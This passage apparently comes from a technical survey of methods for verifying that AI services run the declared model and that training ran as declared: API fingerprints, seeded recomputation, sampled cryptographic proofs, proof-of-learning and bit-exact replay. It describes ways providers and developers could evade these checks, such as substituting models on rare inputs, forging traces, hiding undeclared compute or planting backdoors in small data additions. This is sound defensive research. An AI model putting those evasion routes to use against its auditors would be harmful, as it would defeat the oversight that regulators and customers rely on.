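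Such a prompt greatly reduces the sampling needed in the earlier example. Suppose the genuine model answers "A" and "B" equally often, and the quantised copy always answers "A". The genuine model would give eight identical answers in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)^8, or 0.8%. An auditor who has already recorded both answers from the genuine model can therefore detect the copy from eight one-token answers, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. If the copy handles only half the requests, each answer is "A" with probability 0.75, and the chance of detecting the copy falls to about 10% (0.75^8).

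Chauvin and colleagues found prompts of this kind for 78% of 131 commercial services. In tests on models with up to 9 billion parameters, their method gave a model with one extra training step a higher change score than an unchanged model 87% of the time. They then monitored 53 services for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the host had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Hourly checks would cost $0.52 per service per year on average.

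Some services also reveal the probability of each token they return. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by several of the same researchers, shows that with these probabilities, one token of input and one of output are enough to detect a change to the model as small as a single training step.

Fingerprints protect the developer's secrets well, since the auditor needs only a few prompts and answers. But the test detects only changes made after the auditor takes the fingerprint, so the right model must be running at that point. Moving the model to different chips or software can also trigger the test. A prompt that produces a tie at one provider is only somewhat more likely to produce one at another provider serving the same model, so a fingerprint taken in the auditor's laboratory may not work on the public service.

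### Recomputing a sample of replies

If a trusted machine holds the weights, the verifier can rerun some of the provider's actual replies. A service chooses tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same seed, the verifier can predict nearly every token.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) studied a sampling method in which the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "blue" scores 5.0 and "grey" scores 4.8, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.6. The totals are 5.3 and 5.4, so the model should write "grey". If the provider returned "blue", the gap is 0.1, which a rounding difference might explain. If it returned "green", with a total of 2.4, the gap is 3.0, and rounding is an unlikely explanation. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens.

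More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, 300 tokens from a 4-bit copy had a higher average gap than 300 honest tokens in over 99.9% of comparisons. Reliable detection with a 1% false-alarm rate took about 1,000 tokens. Small changes to the sampling settings were harder to detect. When the setting that controls randomness was raised by a tenth, 10,000 of the resulting tokens had a higher average gap than 10,000 honest tokens in only 77% of comparisons.

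The shared seed matters because a provider can tune a quantised copy to imitate the genuine model's averages. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this by adjusting the copy's randomness, a test based on how unexpected its words were on average performed near chance, but their seed-based test still worked.

The provider does no extra computing for this test, although it must disclose its seeds and sampling method. The verifier processes a finished reply in one pass, which uses a chip three to five times more efficiently than generating the reply token by token. Rechecking 1% of replies would therefore add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing needed to generate all of them.

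Comparing activations, the numbers that a model computes internally, requires even less text. The provider uses an agreed random rule to compress the activations for a token into a few numbers, called a fingerprint, and the verifier repeats the calculation and compares the results. Two tokens were enough to distinguish the 4-bit copy almost perfectly. Detecting a subtler change, 8-bit storage of the model's working memory of the text, required fingerprints of less than half a byte per token when both sides used the same kind of chip, but up to 30 bytes per token when they used different kinds.

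Activation fingerprints show that the genuine model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could write the reply with a cheaper model and then run the genuine one over it to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider would have no financial motive to do this, because it would still have to run the full model. Their own figures show, however, that a model takes less chip time to read text than to write it, so the provider might still save some money.

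They also used the token test on five public services running an open Llama model, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Two looked close to what they advertised, and three diverged more. Two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the difference. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, but by itself it is weak evidence of fraud. The audit set randomness to zero to avoid needing seeds, so a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model at that setting and a different model at others.

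In recomputation, the verifier's machine has access to the weights, the prompts and the replies. A developer can check its own service this way, and anyone can check an open model. For secret models, Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of chips that both sides physically secure, so the check can run without either side taking the weights out. They list building these clusters as remaining work.

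A rival state might also worry that a provider could exploit the tolerance for rounding by hiding messages in choices that the verifier would dismiss as noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to eliminate that tolerance. The provider reports its hardware, its software and how many requests it processed together, and a program on ordinary processors reproduces every rounding decision, so the result must match exactly. The provider can keep its usual inference software.

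### Spot checks on a committed calculation

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that keeps the commitments of a full cryptographic proof but checks only a small part of the calculation. The provider commits to the weights in advance and, for each reply, to the trace of intermediate numbers. The verifier randomly picks one number in the last layer and asks the provider to open it, along with all the numbers and weights that feed into it. If the sum is right, the verifier picks one of those inputs and repeats the check a layer further back, continuing until the checks reach the prompt.

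The researchers first checked isolated numbers, but differences between models tended to appear only in the later layers, so random checks often failed to detect a substitute. They solved this by following a whole path. In their experiments on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the path test caught every substitute that behaved very differently. Producing the evidence took milliseconds, while the zk-SNARKs they used for comparison took minutes.

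The mathematical argument covers a provider that runs another model and honestly records what that model did, but not one that invents a trace. The researchers tried several ways of forging traces, and all of them failed. They acknowledge, however, that more sophisticated tampering with a language model's output could make detection very unlikely, and they leave full security as an open problem.

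The verifier needs only the two commitments to start, but each check reveals some activations and weights, so repeated checks expose more of the model. Zero-knowledge proofs for the opened parts could prevent this, but would require more computation.

### Test questions inside a private prompt

Private inference lets a customer hide a prompt from the provider that runs the model on it, for example by splitting the data between two parties so that neither can read it alone. Pal and colleagues noticed that a provider that cannot read the prompt also cannot tell which parts of it are a test.

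In the basic method, the customer inserts three extra tokens at random positions and blocks them from affecting the real prompt. The customer then compares the scores returned after these tokens with scores that a trusted party computed in advance from the genuine model. On the models tested, rounding noise changed the scores by a total of at most 11. A single step of extra training changed them by at least 471, and storing the model in 8-bit form changed them by at least 3,499.

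With a 100-token prompt, the provider has about one chance in 177,000 of guessing all three positions. But it could skip a single token and still pass 97% of the time, because it would probably skip a real one. A second version therefore mixes a secret signal, one of 100 possibilities, into every real token and uses a small trained component to recover it from the output with about 99% accuracy. If the errors were independent, an honest provider would get all 128 tokens of a prompt right only 28% of the time. The customer would therefore have to tolerate a few mismatches, and a dishonest provider could skip a few tokens and still pass.

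The checks add little overhead to private inference, but private inference is itself slow. The second version took 38 minutes to produce 100 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model. That was about 15 times faster than the proof system zkLLM on the same hardware, though FlashProve has since far exceeded zkLLM's speed. The method also assumes that the weights are public and that the parties handling the split data do not collude. It suits a customer who already wants privacy and would like verification too.

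### Are frequent cheap checks enough?

Almost any of these methods can easily catch a substitute from a different model family. Small fine-tunes (models with a little extra training) are harder to catch from the text alone, but they show up clearly in internal scores. Substitutions limited to rare inputs are the hardest to catch. If a provider uses the genuine model for everything except questions on one topic, it will pass even the most sensitive tests on other topics. Checking real replies helps only if the sample includes an affected one, so, like sampled proofs, it usually misses rare substitutions.

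Routine commercial cheating is easier to deter. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* argues that a severe penalty can deter it even if each check is weak, because a provider that keeps substituting models will fail one before long. If each check has a 5% chance of catching a substitution, a provider that always cheats has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 independent checks.

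Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate, hourly testing would wrongly flag an honest provider about 88 times a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted only changes that lasted at least four days, but harmless formatting differences can last much longer. Zhu and colleagues traced one apparent substitution, which an older test flagged every time, to a missing space at the start of each reply. A sensible auditor would use tests that need few resources to decide where to look, then ask for recomputation or a full proof before imposing a penalty.

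The provider must also be unable to recognise the test prompts, or it can send them to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts for this reason. The one-token prompts that make fingerprinting cheap look nothing like normal traffic, so a provider that knew about the method could probably spot them.

With these precautions, frequent cheap checks seem enough to deter an established company selling access to an open model, since cheating would earn it a little on each reply and could drive away its customers. They are less likely to deter a reseller that can close and reopen under another name, and they offer little protection from an intruder or a rival state that needs to alter only one important answer.

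## Cryptographic proofs about how a model was trained

Proofs of inference and statistical tests can tie an answer to a set of weights, but they don't show where the weights came from. A regulator who wants to know whether training stayed within a computing limit, or used only permitted data, needs evidence about the training itself. In principle, a developer could supply it with a zero-knowledge proof that a committed training procedure, applied to committed data and starting weights, produced the committed final weights, without revealing the procedure, the data or any of the weights.

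Researchers have produced cryptographic proofs of training for small networks and for light adjustments to larger ones, but nobody has produced one for the full training of a large language model. *zkLLMPoT* says that proving full training would take too much computation to be practical, and certifies a finished model's score instead.

### What a training step adds

A toy model might have a single weight, 2, and multiply its input by that weight. Given the input 3, it outputs 6, but the correct answer is 9. Calculating the 6 is the forward pass, which is all that inference needs. In the backward pass, software calculates how changing the weight would affect the error. If the error is half the squared difference between the output and the answer, its slope is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9, so a slightly larger weight would reduce the error. The optimiser, which is the rule for updating weights, then increases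 the weight slightly to 2 + 0.01 × 9 = 2.09, and the next training step starts from there.

A proof of training has to cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimiser's update. In a language model, each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to compute the gradient for each weight. Common optimisers also perform a square root and a division for every weight, which are awkward in a finite field. The prover has to keep all these numbers in its trace. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that one light fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters took about 2.9 TB of memory in total, roughly 200 times the size of the weights at 16 bits each. It fitted on an 80 GB chip only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

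A provider can prove one reply without proving the next, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and a large run may take hundreds of thousands or even millions of steps. Developers also spread the work over thousands of chips, which have to add their gradients together at every step, and the order of addition can change the rounded total. A rounding difference might change one word during inference, but during training it changes the weights and therefore every later step.

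### What researchers have proved so far

*zkDL* (2023) reports proving a weight update in under a second for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters, using 64 training examples per update. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues took 22 minutes to prove each update for a network of the same size, a simplified version of the image classifier VGG-11, using only 16 examples per update.

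The two times are hard to compare because the later system, Kaizen, does more. At each update, it proves both the new step and the validity of the previous proof, so the latest proof covers the whole run so far. That proof is 1.36 MB and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps came before. But each update takes 22 minutes to prove, so proving 100,000 updates would take over four years, for a network about 40,000 times smaller than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that repeating the training without a cryptographic proof was about 220 times more efficient, though this requires an auditor who is allowed to see the data.

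*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied training proofs to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The system, since renamed VeriLoRA, produces proofs for low-rank adaptation, a popular kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices beside them. The error still has to travel back through the whole model, so the proof includes a real backward pass, but the optimiser updates only the small matrices.

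For the slowest 13-billion-parameter model, proving one step on one example took 249 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step. Making the commitments took another 554 seconds, for a total of over 13 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on one example each would take nine days to prove. Checking the proof of a step took less than four seconds.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof of this kind that fails if the trainer uses an example from outside the permitted set, skips or reorders updates, or changes the agreed settings. The proof can also hide which examples the trainer drew. But it starts from a finished training set, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) found that current systems cannot fully verify how a developer collects and processes the raw data.

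### The price of proving a whole run

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the proof would take 5 × 10^31 operations. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example could finish the training in 58 days but would then need about 79,000 years to prove it. Proving it in another 58 days would take 10 billion chips. If the training cost $100 million, the proof would cost $50 trillion.

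The estimate dates from 2025, and FlashProve has since reduced the overhead for inference to about 72 times. At the same overhead, proving a $100 million training run would still cost $7.2 billion. Few developers would agree to that, so a workable system probably cannot prove every operation.

### Recording everything and proving a sample

Peigné and colleagues propose that the developer train on ordinary chips, publish hashes of the intermediate numbers along the way, and prove only a random sample of the work. They have designed this system but not built it. The design covers dense pre-training, the long first stage of training for a model that uses all its weights on every token.

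Before training starts, the developer publishes a hash that commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a machine-readable description of one training step. The description lists the operations in each layer, the rounding rules, the optimiser and the seed that determines which examples are used at each step. The auditor gets only a hash of this description, so the architecture stays secret apart from the number of layers and the rough size of the model.

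The auditor then picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer has to run one full training step on them and prove that it did. The developer cannot prepare the step in advance because it doesn't know which examples will be picked. Without this opening test, the commitment would have no link to any real computation.

During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers per layer at every step. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, this is about 35 GB per step. Each published entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so the developer cannot later alter one entry without changing all the entries after it.

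A dishonest developer could still invent a consistent set of entries for a run that never happened. The design therefore adds a recorder, outside the developer's control, to the cables between servers. When a model is spread over many servers, intermediate results and gradients must travel through these cables, so the same numbers should appear in both records.

When the run ends, the auditor signs the last entry, which freezes the record. Only then does the auditor reveal the secret seed that selects the steps, layers and numbers to check. The auditor committed to this seed before training began, so neither side can steer the selection. For each selected step, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the step and proves that the sampled numbers are correct.

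### Checking a single number

Proofs of inference save work by multiplying both sides of a matrix equation by random numbers, but this only works with exact arithmetic. Training chips round as they add, so the two sides would differ slightly even for a correct product, and honest developers would fail the test. Peigné and colleagues instead keep the chips' own arithmetic and recompute individual entries of the product, including the rounding.

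The earlier example of a matrix product had 43 in its bottom left corner:

```
| 1  2 |   | 5  6 |   | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | × | 7  8 | = | 43  50 |
```

To prove that entry, the developer proves that the row (3, 4) comes from the hashed layer input, the column (5, 7) from the hashed weights, and the 43 from the hashed layer output. The proof also recalculates 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43, adding in the same order as the chip. If the result was sent to another server, the proof confirms that 43 appears in the right place in the recorded message. The auditor learns that these checks pass but never sees the numbers.

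In Llama 3.1 405B, a row can hold 16,384 numbers, and each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, so describing one entry of a matrix product takes about 1.5 million equations. Checking every entry of every matrix product would take about 5.5 × 10^18 equations per step. Sampling reduces this to about 2.6 × 10^13.

### What the sample misses

Peigné and colleagues recommend 4,605 random checks per matrix. As with other spot checks, the chance of missing every false entry depends on how rare they are:

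| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 4,605 checks miss them | Checks needed for a miss chance of 10^-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10^-20 | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | about 1% | 46,052 |
| 0.01% | about 63% | about 460,000 |

In the example, the output of one layer has about 34 million entries, so 0.01% is roughly 3,400 of them. It is an open question whether a cheater could achieve anything useful by changing so few numbers.

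These odds apply only once the auditor has selected the right matrix in the right step. If 1% of all steps are false, a random sample of 1,000 steps has a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one false step. But if only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, a sample of that size will miss it 99% of the time.

More checks cost more money. For a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, Peigné and colleagues suggest this mix:

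| What the developer proves | Cost of each proof | Number of proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or about 0.33% of the training budget. But if 1% of the steps were false, the ten full-step proofs would miss all of them about 90% of the time. The cheaper proofs cover many more steps, but only a small part of each, so they could easily miss a change confined to a few operations. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the budget, which is more than the paper's highest estimate for the whole system.

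### A FLOP counter inside the proof

The developer can also commit to a maximum number of FLOP before training. The proof for each step then adds that step's FLOP to a running total and checks that the total is within the limit. If each step takes 4 × 10^20 FLOP and the limit is 10^26, the total reaches the limit after 250,000 steps, and no valid proof can exist for step 250,001. The addition and comparison take almost no compute.

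The counter takes the FLOP per step from the committed description. It does not measure what the chips did, so its value depends on whether the auditor would notice undeclared work. Peigné and colleagues consider four ways to hide some:

- Wider layers than declared would give the Merkle tree of the weights the wrong shape, and the first opening would fail.
- Extra layers would produce gradients that don't match those of the declared model.
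- Extra steps would cause more rounds of network traffic than the published record has entries.
- Extra data would leave some steps with examples from outside the committed dataset. A developer that trained on twice the declared data would have undeclared examples in half its steps, and seven random checks would find one with 99% probability. For 10% more data, it would take 49 checks.

An auditor who cares only about the computing limit could run these checks for an estimated $15,000 to $25,000.

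A more serious gap is that the commitment fixes the starting weights but does not show that they were untrained. A developer could spend 10^26 FLOP in secret, commit to the resulting weights as its starting point, and set the counter to zero. An agreed rule for generating the starting weights would close this gap, but Peigné and colleagues have not yet worked out the details. In principle, the developer could also swap in secretly trained weights halfway through the run, in a single false step. Checking a sample of 1,000 out of 100,000 steps would catch this only about 1% of the time.

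### Where the 2% to 10% comes from

Peigné and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and that a proof of concept ready for deployment would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. They estimate that specially designed verification chips would take six to ten years.

The largest part of the overhead comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that repeating a step gives exactly the same result. In the paper's tests on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100 chips, this slowed training by 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% for sequences of 8,192. The paper estimates that hashing adds another 0.5% to 1.5%. Nobody has measured the total overhead on a large run.

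Large runs usually split each layer across the chips inside a server as well, and there the existing ways of fixing the order reduce the bandwidth between chips by at least 64%. The paper's guesses for the further increase in total training time range from very little to 6–10%. A purpose-built program might avoid the loss, but it has not been written yet.

How long proving would take is also uncertain. A full-step proof would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips if each chip could process a million equations a second, but that speed may be optimistic, according to the paper.

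Storage limits how long the auditor can wait before asking about a training step. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model is 810 GB, so keeping the weights from the last 100 steps would take 81 TB. To answer questions about older steps, the developer would have to keep far more copies or rebuild the missing weights exactly from saved checkpoints. If the developer cannot open a commitment, the auditor has to treat that as a failure, just like a missing proof of inference.

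Honest developers will sometimes fail verification too, because chips flip bits without reporting an error, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size. A cheater could pass off a deliberate change as one of these faults, and nobody has a reliable test to tell the two apart.

### Has anybody proved backpropagation?

The calculation in the backward pass is usually called backpropagation. Peigné and colleagues call a zero-knowledge proof of it their riskiest milestone, and at one point they state that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with a million or more parameters. That seems wrong, since zkDL and Kaizen each proved backpropagation for a network with 10 million parameters, and VeriLoRA proved it through a model with 13 billion.

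Elsewhere, the paper limits the claim to language models in native floating-point arithmetic, the rounded decimals that training chips use. The earlier systems all converted the decimals to integers first. The narrower claim is consistent with all three results.

The conversion is a bigger problem for training than for inference, where a provider can serve the integer version. If a developer trained in decimals and then repeated the run in integers for the proof, rounding differences would build up over the steps and the second run would end with different weights. The developer could avoid this by training in integers from the start, but no developer has pre-trained a leading model entirely in 8-bit integers.

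The alternative is to write equations that reproduce a chip's rounding exactly, and each type of chip rounds and adds in its own way. Peigné and colleagues would consider it a success to prove a training step for a language model with at least a million parameters, with gradients that match the chip's to the last bit. If that proved impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

### What the design leaves out

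The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include several of the strongest open models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Their routers select experts during the run, so the developer cannot list the exact operations in advance. The developer would have to commit to the routers' choices at every step and prove those as well.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive, so much of the training data does not exist when the developer makes its commitment. Peigné and colleagues suggest committing to the random seeds and the scoring rule instead, and starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a fixed program can score. If the score came from another trained model, the developer would have to prove that model's training too.

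Training across several data centres would need a trustworthy recorder on every link, including those owned by other companies. Traffic between chips inside one server never reaches the recorders. The paper treats all of these as additions to the design, and none exists yet.

Even with all these additions, a developer could train a second model on other chips and never publish a commitment for it. The auditor would have no record to sample and no counter to read for that second run, and the proofs for the declared run would still be valid.

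## Replaying training and tracing its data

A training proof requires a lot of computation because the verifier can't see the data or repeat the work. If both sides trust a machine with the secrets, it can rerun part of the training and compare its results with the developer's. Checking 1% of a run takes about 1% of the original computation, plus the developer's overhead for making the run repeatable.

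The developer must save checkpoints during training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and everything else that affects the next step, such as the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the dataset. The trusted machine loads one checkpoint, trains on the examples the developer says came next, and should reach the following checkpoint.

### Proof-of-learning

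*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version of this for ownership disputes. The real developer can keep a log of the training run, which a thief who copies the model's weights would not have. The log contains checkpoints, the training settings, and the order and hashes of the training examples. The verifier replays the stretches of training where the weights changed most, because someone who invents checkpoints to save work will probably have to make large jumps between them.

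To test how closely a replay would match the original, researchers trained small image classifiers for 78,000 steps, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order. For the smaller classifier, the gap between the two results was 0.001 after one step but about 0.96 after the whole run, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. A verifier therefore has to replay short stretches, each starting from one of the developer's own checkpoints, and accept any result within a set tolerance.

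The verifier also has to check the weights the run started from. Random starting weights follow a known statistical distribution, and a simple test could detect that the smaller classifier's weights had departed from it after about seven steps of training. A developer that starts from an existing model must supply a log for that model too.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a convincing log by working backwards from the finished weights would take at least as much computing as training, but they did not report how often their checks would catch a forged log. By 2022, other researchers had shown that early schemes of this kind could be forged.

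### Proof-of-training-data

Unlike the thief, a regulator's opponent did train the model. This developer wants to hide what went into it and may be willing to spend extra computing on a false log. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for governments facing such developers. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Developers would keep enough information about each run to show inspectors how training had produced those weights, and governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. The snapshots would tie the log to real hardware, because an inspector could ask which declared run each one came from. But the plan needed a stronger form of proof-of-learning than existed at the time.

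*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offered a first attempt, called proof-of-training-data. Its main fix stops the developer from choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer hashes every training example, combines the hashes, and uses the result as the seed for both. Changing one character in one example changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order. This makes it much harder to construct a second dataset that appears to lead to the same model.

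They also found a low-compute way to spot invented checkpoints. Just after training on a text, a language model predicts it slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. Texts from the seventh stretch of training should therefore show their greatest advantage at the seventh checkpoint, a pattern that an invented checkpoint lacks.

The same effect limits how much data a developer can falsely claim to have trained on. The verifier sets aside texts that the model never trained on and finds the level of improvement between two checkpoints that 10% of them fail to reach. If the developer had trained on none of the texts it claims to have used between those checkpoints, about 10% of those texts would also fail to reach that level. If only 1% fail, the developer can have skipped at most about a tenth of them.

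Choi and colleagues tried these tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. The tests used 1% of the data and took about 1.3% as much compute as training. Across 20 random seeds, they consistently distinguished honest stretches of training from those where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

Secret additions were harder to catch. The researchers added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of computer code to a single stretch of training. The memorisation test did not detect either addition, because a verifier cannot test texts it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved unusually far in that stretch, and replaying it exposed both additions. Replaying one stretch out of 18 means repeating about 5.6% of the whole run.

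Their definition of a valid protocol includes error rates for rejecting honest developers and for accepting false datasets, but they did not establish either rate for the combined tests. They expect the tests to miss modest additions of data to a few stretches of training. These additions could include a single copyrighted book or the few examples needed to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Like the design by Peigné and colleagues, the scheme does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

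### Why two machines disagree

Replays differ from the original partly because chips add rounded numbers in different orders. Chips with different numbers of computing units divide a long sum among those units differently. Even on one chip, delays in fetching numbers from memory can change the order.

The same line of code can also become different instructions on different machines. To calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 with three significant digits, one chip may round the product, 5.6088, to 5.61 and then subtract, which gives 0.01. Another may do both operations before rounding, which gives 0.0088.

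Training software often has a deterministic mode, but *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that this only makes results repeatable on the same machine. A different type of chip running the same code may still produce different results.

A tolerance allows for these differences, but it also lets a cheating developer make small changes undetected. If the tolerance were 1% of the distance between unrelated models and the log had 100 checkpoints, a developer could shift the weights by that 1% in the same direction each time and end up with an entirely different model while passing every replay. Real tolerances may be tighter, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the weights could add a backdoor that their tests would miss.

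### Getting exactly the same numbers

The 2024 paper *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* removes the tolerance by recording how the developer's chip rounded. The developer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer. If the developer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The log records that the developer's chip rounded down, so the auditor rounds down as well. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical models. For each step of training GPT-2, the log took up about 20 MB, although the auditor needed it for only about 21 roundings.

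A dishonest developer could falsify some of these entries, but this would only let it choose among models that differ in a handful of roundings. The researchers think this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, though they leave a full analysis to future work.

In this scheme, the auditor repeats the entire run, and each side builds a Merkle tree over its checkpoints. If the roots differ, the two sides follow the mismatch down the tree to find the first stretch where the runs diverge, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then needs to replay only that stretch. This works well for small models, but auditing a $100 million run would cost another $100 million.

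Donaghy and colleagues' software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, disables the combined multiply-and-add instruction, and calculates each random number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. They used it to train Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on about 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay a training step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and compare the result bit for bit.

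The developers published all the data and a checkpoint every 100 steps so that volunteers could divide up the audit. To check a given step, a volunteer may have to replay up to 100 steps from the last checkpoint. At the training speed the developers report, one H100 would take about 15 minutes per step, or roughly a day in the worst case. Donaghy and colleagues say their method can prove that the model was trained exactly as declared, but only if the volunteers together check every step.

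Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, limited their replay to the same type of chip and the same software. They reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| System | Largest model in the cost tests | Where the replay matches exactly | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Three types of Nvidia chip | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long |
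| Donaghy and colleagues | Open-1B, 1.6 billion parameters | Nvidia and Apple chips, ordinary processors | Training takes about 5 times as long |
| Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model | Same type of chip, same software | Training takes 13% to 50% longer |

The figure for Open-1B excludes hashing the model's state at every step. With that hashing, training takes about 6.7 times the computing resources of ordinary training. In the fine-tuning tests, recording and hashing added less than 1%, and nearly all the overhead came from making the calculations repeatable. The overhead reached 50% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, far above the 1.6% that Peigné and colleagues measured at that length, so the overhead of repeatable calculations probably depends heavily on the software and chips.

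### Choosing which steps to replay

Exact matching removes the tolerance, but an auditor who replays only a sample can still miss false steps. If five steps in a 200-step run are false, an auditor who checks ten at random has only a 23% chance of finding at least one of them, and would need to check 74 for a 90% chance.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve on this by first checking the steps with the most unusual changes in the model's error or weights. When they quadrupled the learning rate at five steps, making the weight updates too large, 19 checks were enough. When they instead skipped the update at five steps, most of the unusual-looking steps were honest, and two of three runs needed 92 checks. The developer also supplies the numbers used for the ranking and could smooth them. Ranking therefore works best alongside random checks, as a way to catch mistakes or cheating that shows up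 in the reported numbers.

They also tested the whole procedure on a 100-step run with three planted falsehoods. The developer sealed its records before the auditor drew ten random steps to check. The auditor accepted seven, then found that the developer had reported an update of size zero where the replay gave 0.085. By then it had replayed 34 steps, some more than once. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training, so even partial replay added substantial computing time in such a short run.

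### Keeping the replay private

The auditors in these trials could see the data and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer could give the verifier only hashes, and supply the full files on a secure cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call such shared infrastructure between rival states "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

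*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that replays parts of training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a chip whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read or alter. The main training runs outside the TEE. AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of layers and sends the client hashes of the numbers that pass between them. Later, the TEE recomputes selected blocks, one at a time to keep the task small enough, and compares the results. The client doesn't need to see the weights but has to trust the hardware.

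A developer can still give a trusted machine code and data designed to make a partial replay misleading. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code and data as an open problem.

### Five claims about data

Replay can tie a model to a committed dataset. But when a developer says that it used only permitted data, it may be making several claims, which need different evidence:

- A particular file was in the training set.
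- A particular file was not in the training set.
- The training set passed a stated filter.
- The developer obtained the data lawfully.
- The training set contains no outputs from other models.

A Merkle tree can support the first two claims if the developer sorts the files by their hashes. Here the hashes are shortened to two digits:

```
                root
              /      \
          h12          h34
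         /   \        /   \
       17     42    58     91
```

Suppose a publisher has an article whose hash is 58. The developer can prove that the article is in the committed set by handing over 91 and h12, which the verifier can combine with 58 to recompute the published root. To confirm that training used the article, the verifier would have to replay the relevant step.

Another publisher's article has the hash 50. To prove that the article is absent, the developer shows that 42 and 58 are neighbours in the tree. If the list is in order, 50 could only appear between them. The developer also has to prove that the list is in order, and can use a zero-knowledge proof to do this without revealing the files.

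Suppose the developer had changed one comma in the second publisher's article before adding it to the set. The altered file's hash, 91, would be in the tree, but the proof that the original's hash, 50, is absent would still be valid. A paraphrase, a translation or a long quotation in a blog post would also go undetected. The proof excludes only one exact sequence of characters, but the publisher probably cares about the article's content.

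The exclusion claim also depends on training having used no data outside the tree, and sampled replay tends to miss an addition as small as one file. A developer may instead say that it trained on the file and later removed its influence, but *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses training logs to argue that such removal is not always well defined.

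### What a filter can show

To catch paraphrases, the developer can run a program that compares the meaning of each training file with that of the forbidden article. The developer can then claim that every file in the committed set passed this filter. A trusted machine could rerun the filter on the files, or the developer could prove the results in zero knowledge.

Either method shows the filter's results, which may be wrong. If the raw data contains 10,000 forbidden documents and the filter catches 99% of them, 100 will remain, and the claim that the data passed the filter will still be true. A developer that knows how the filter works could also rewrite forbidden documents until they pass.

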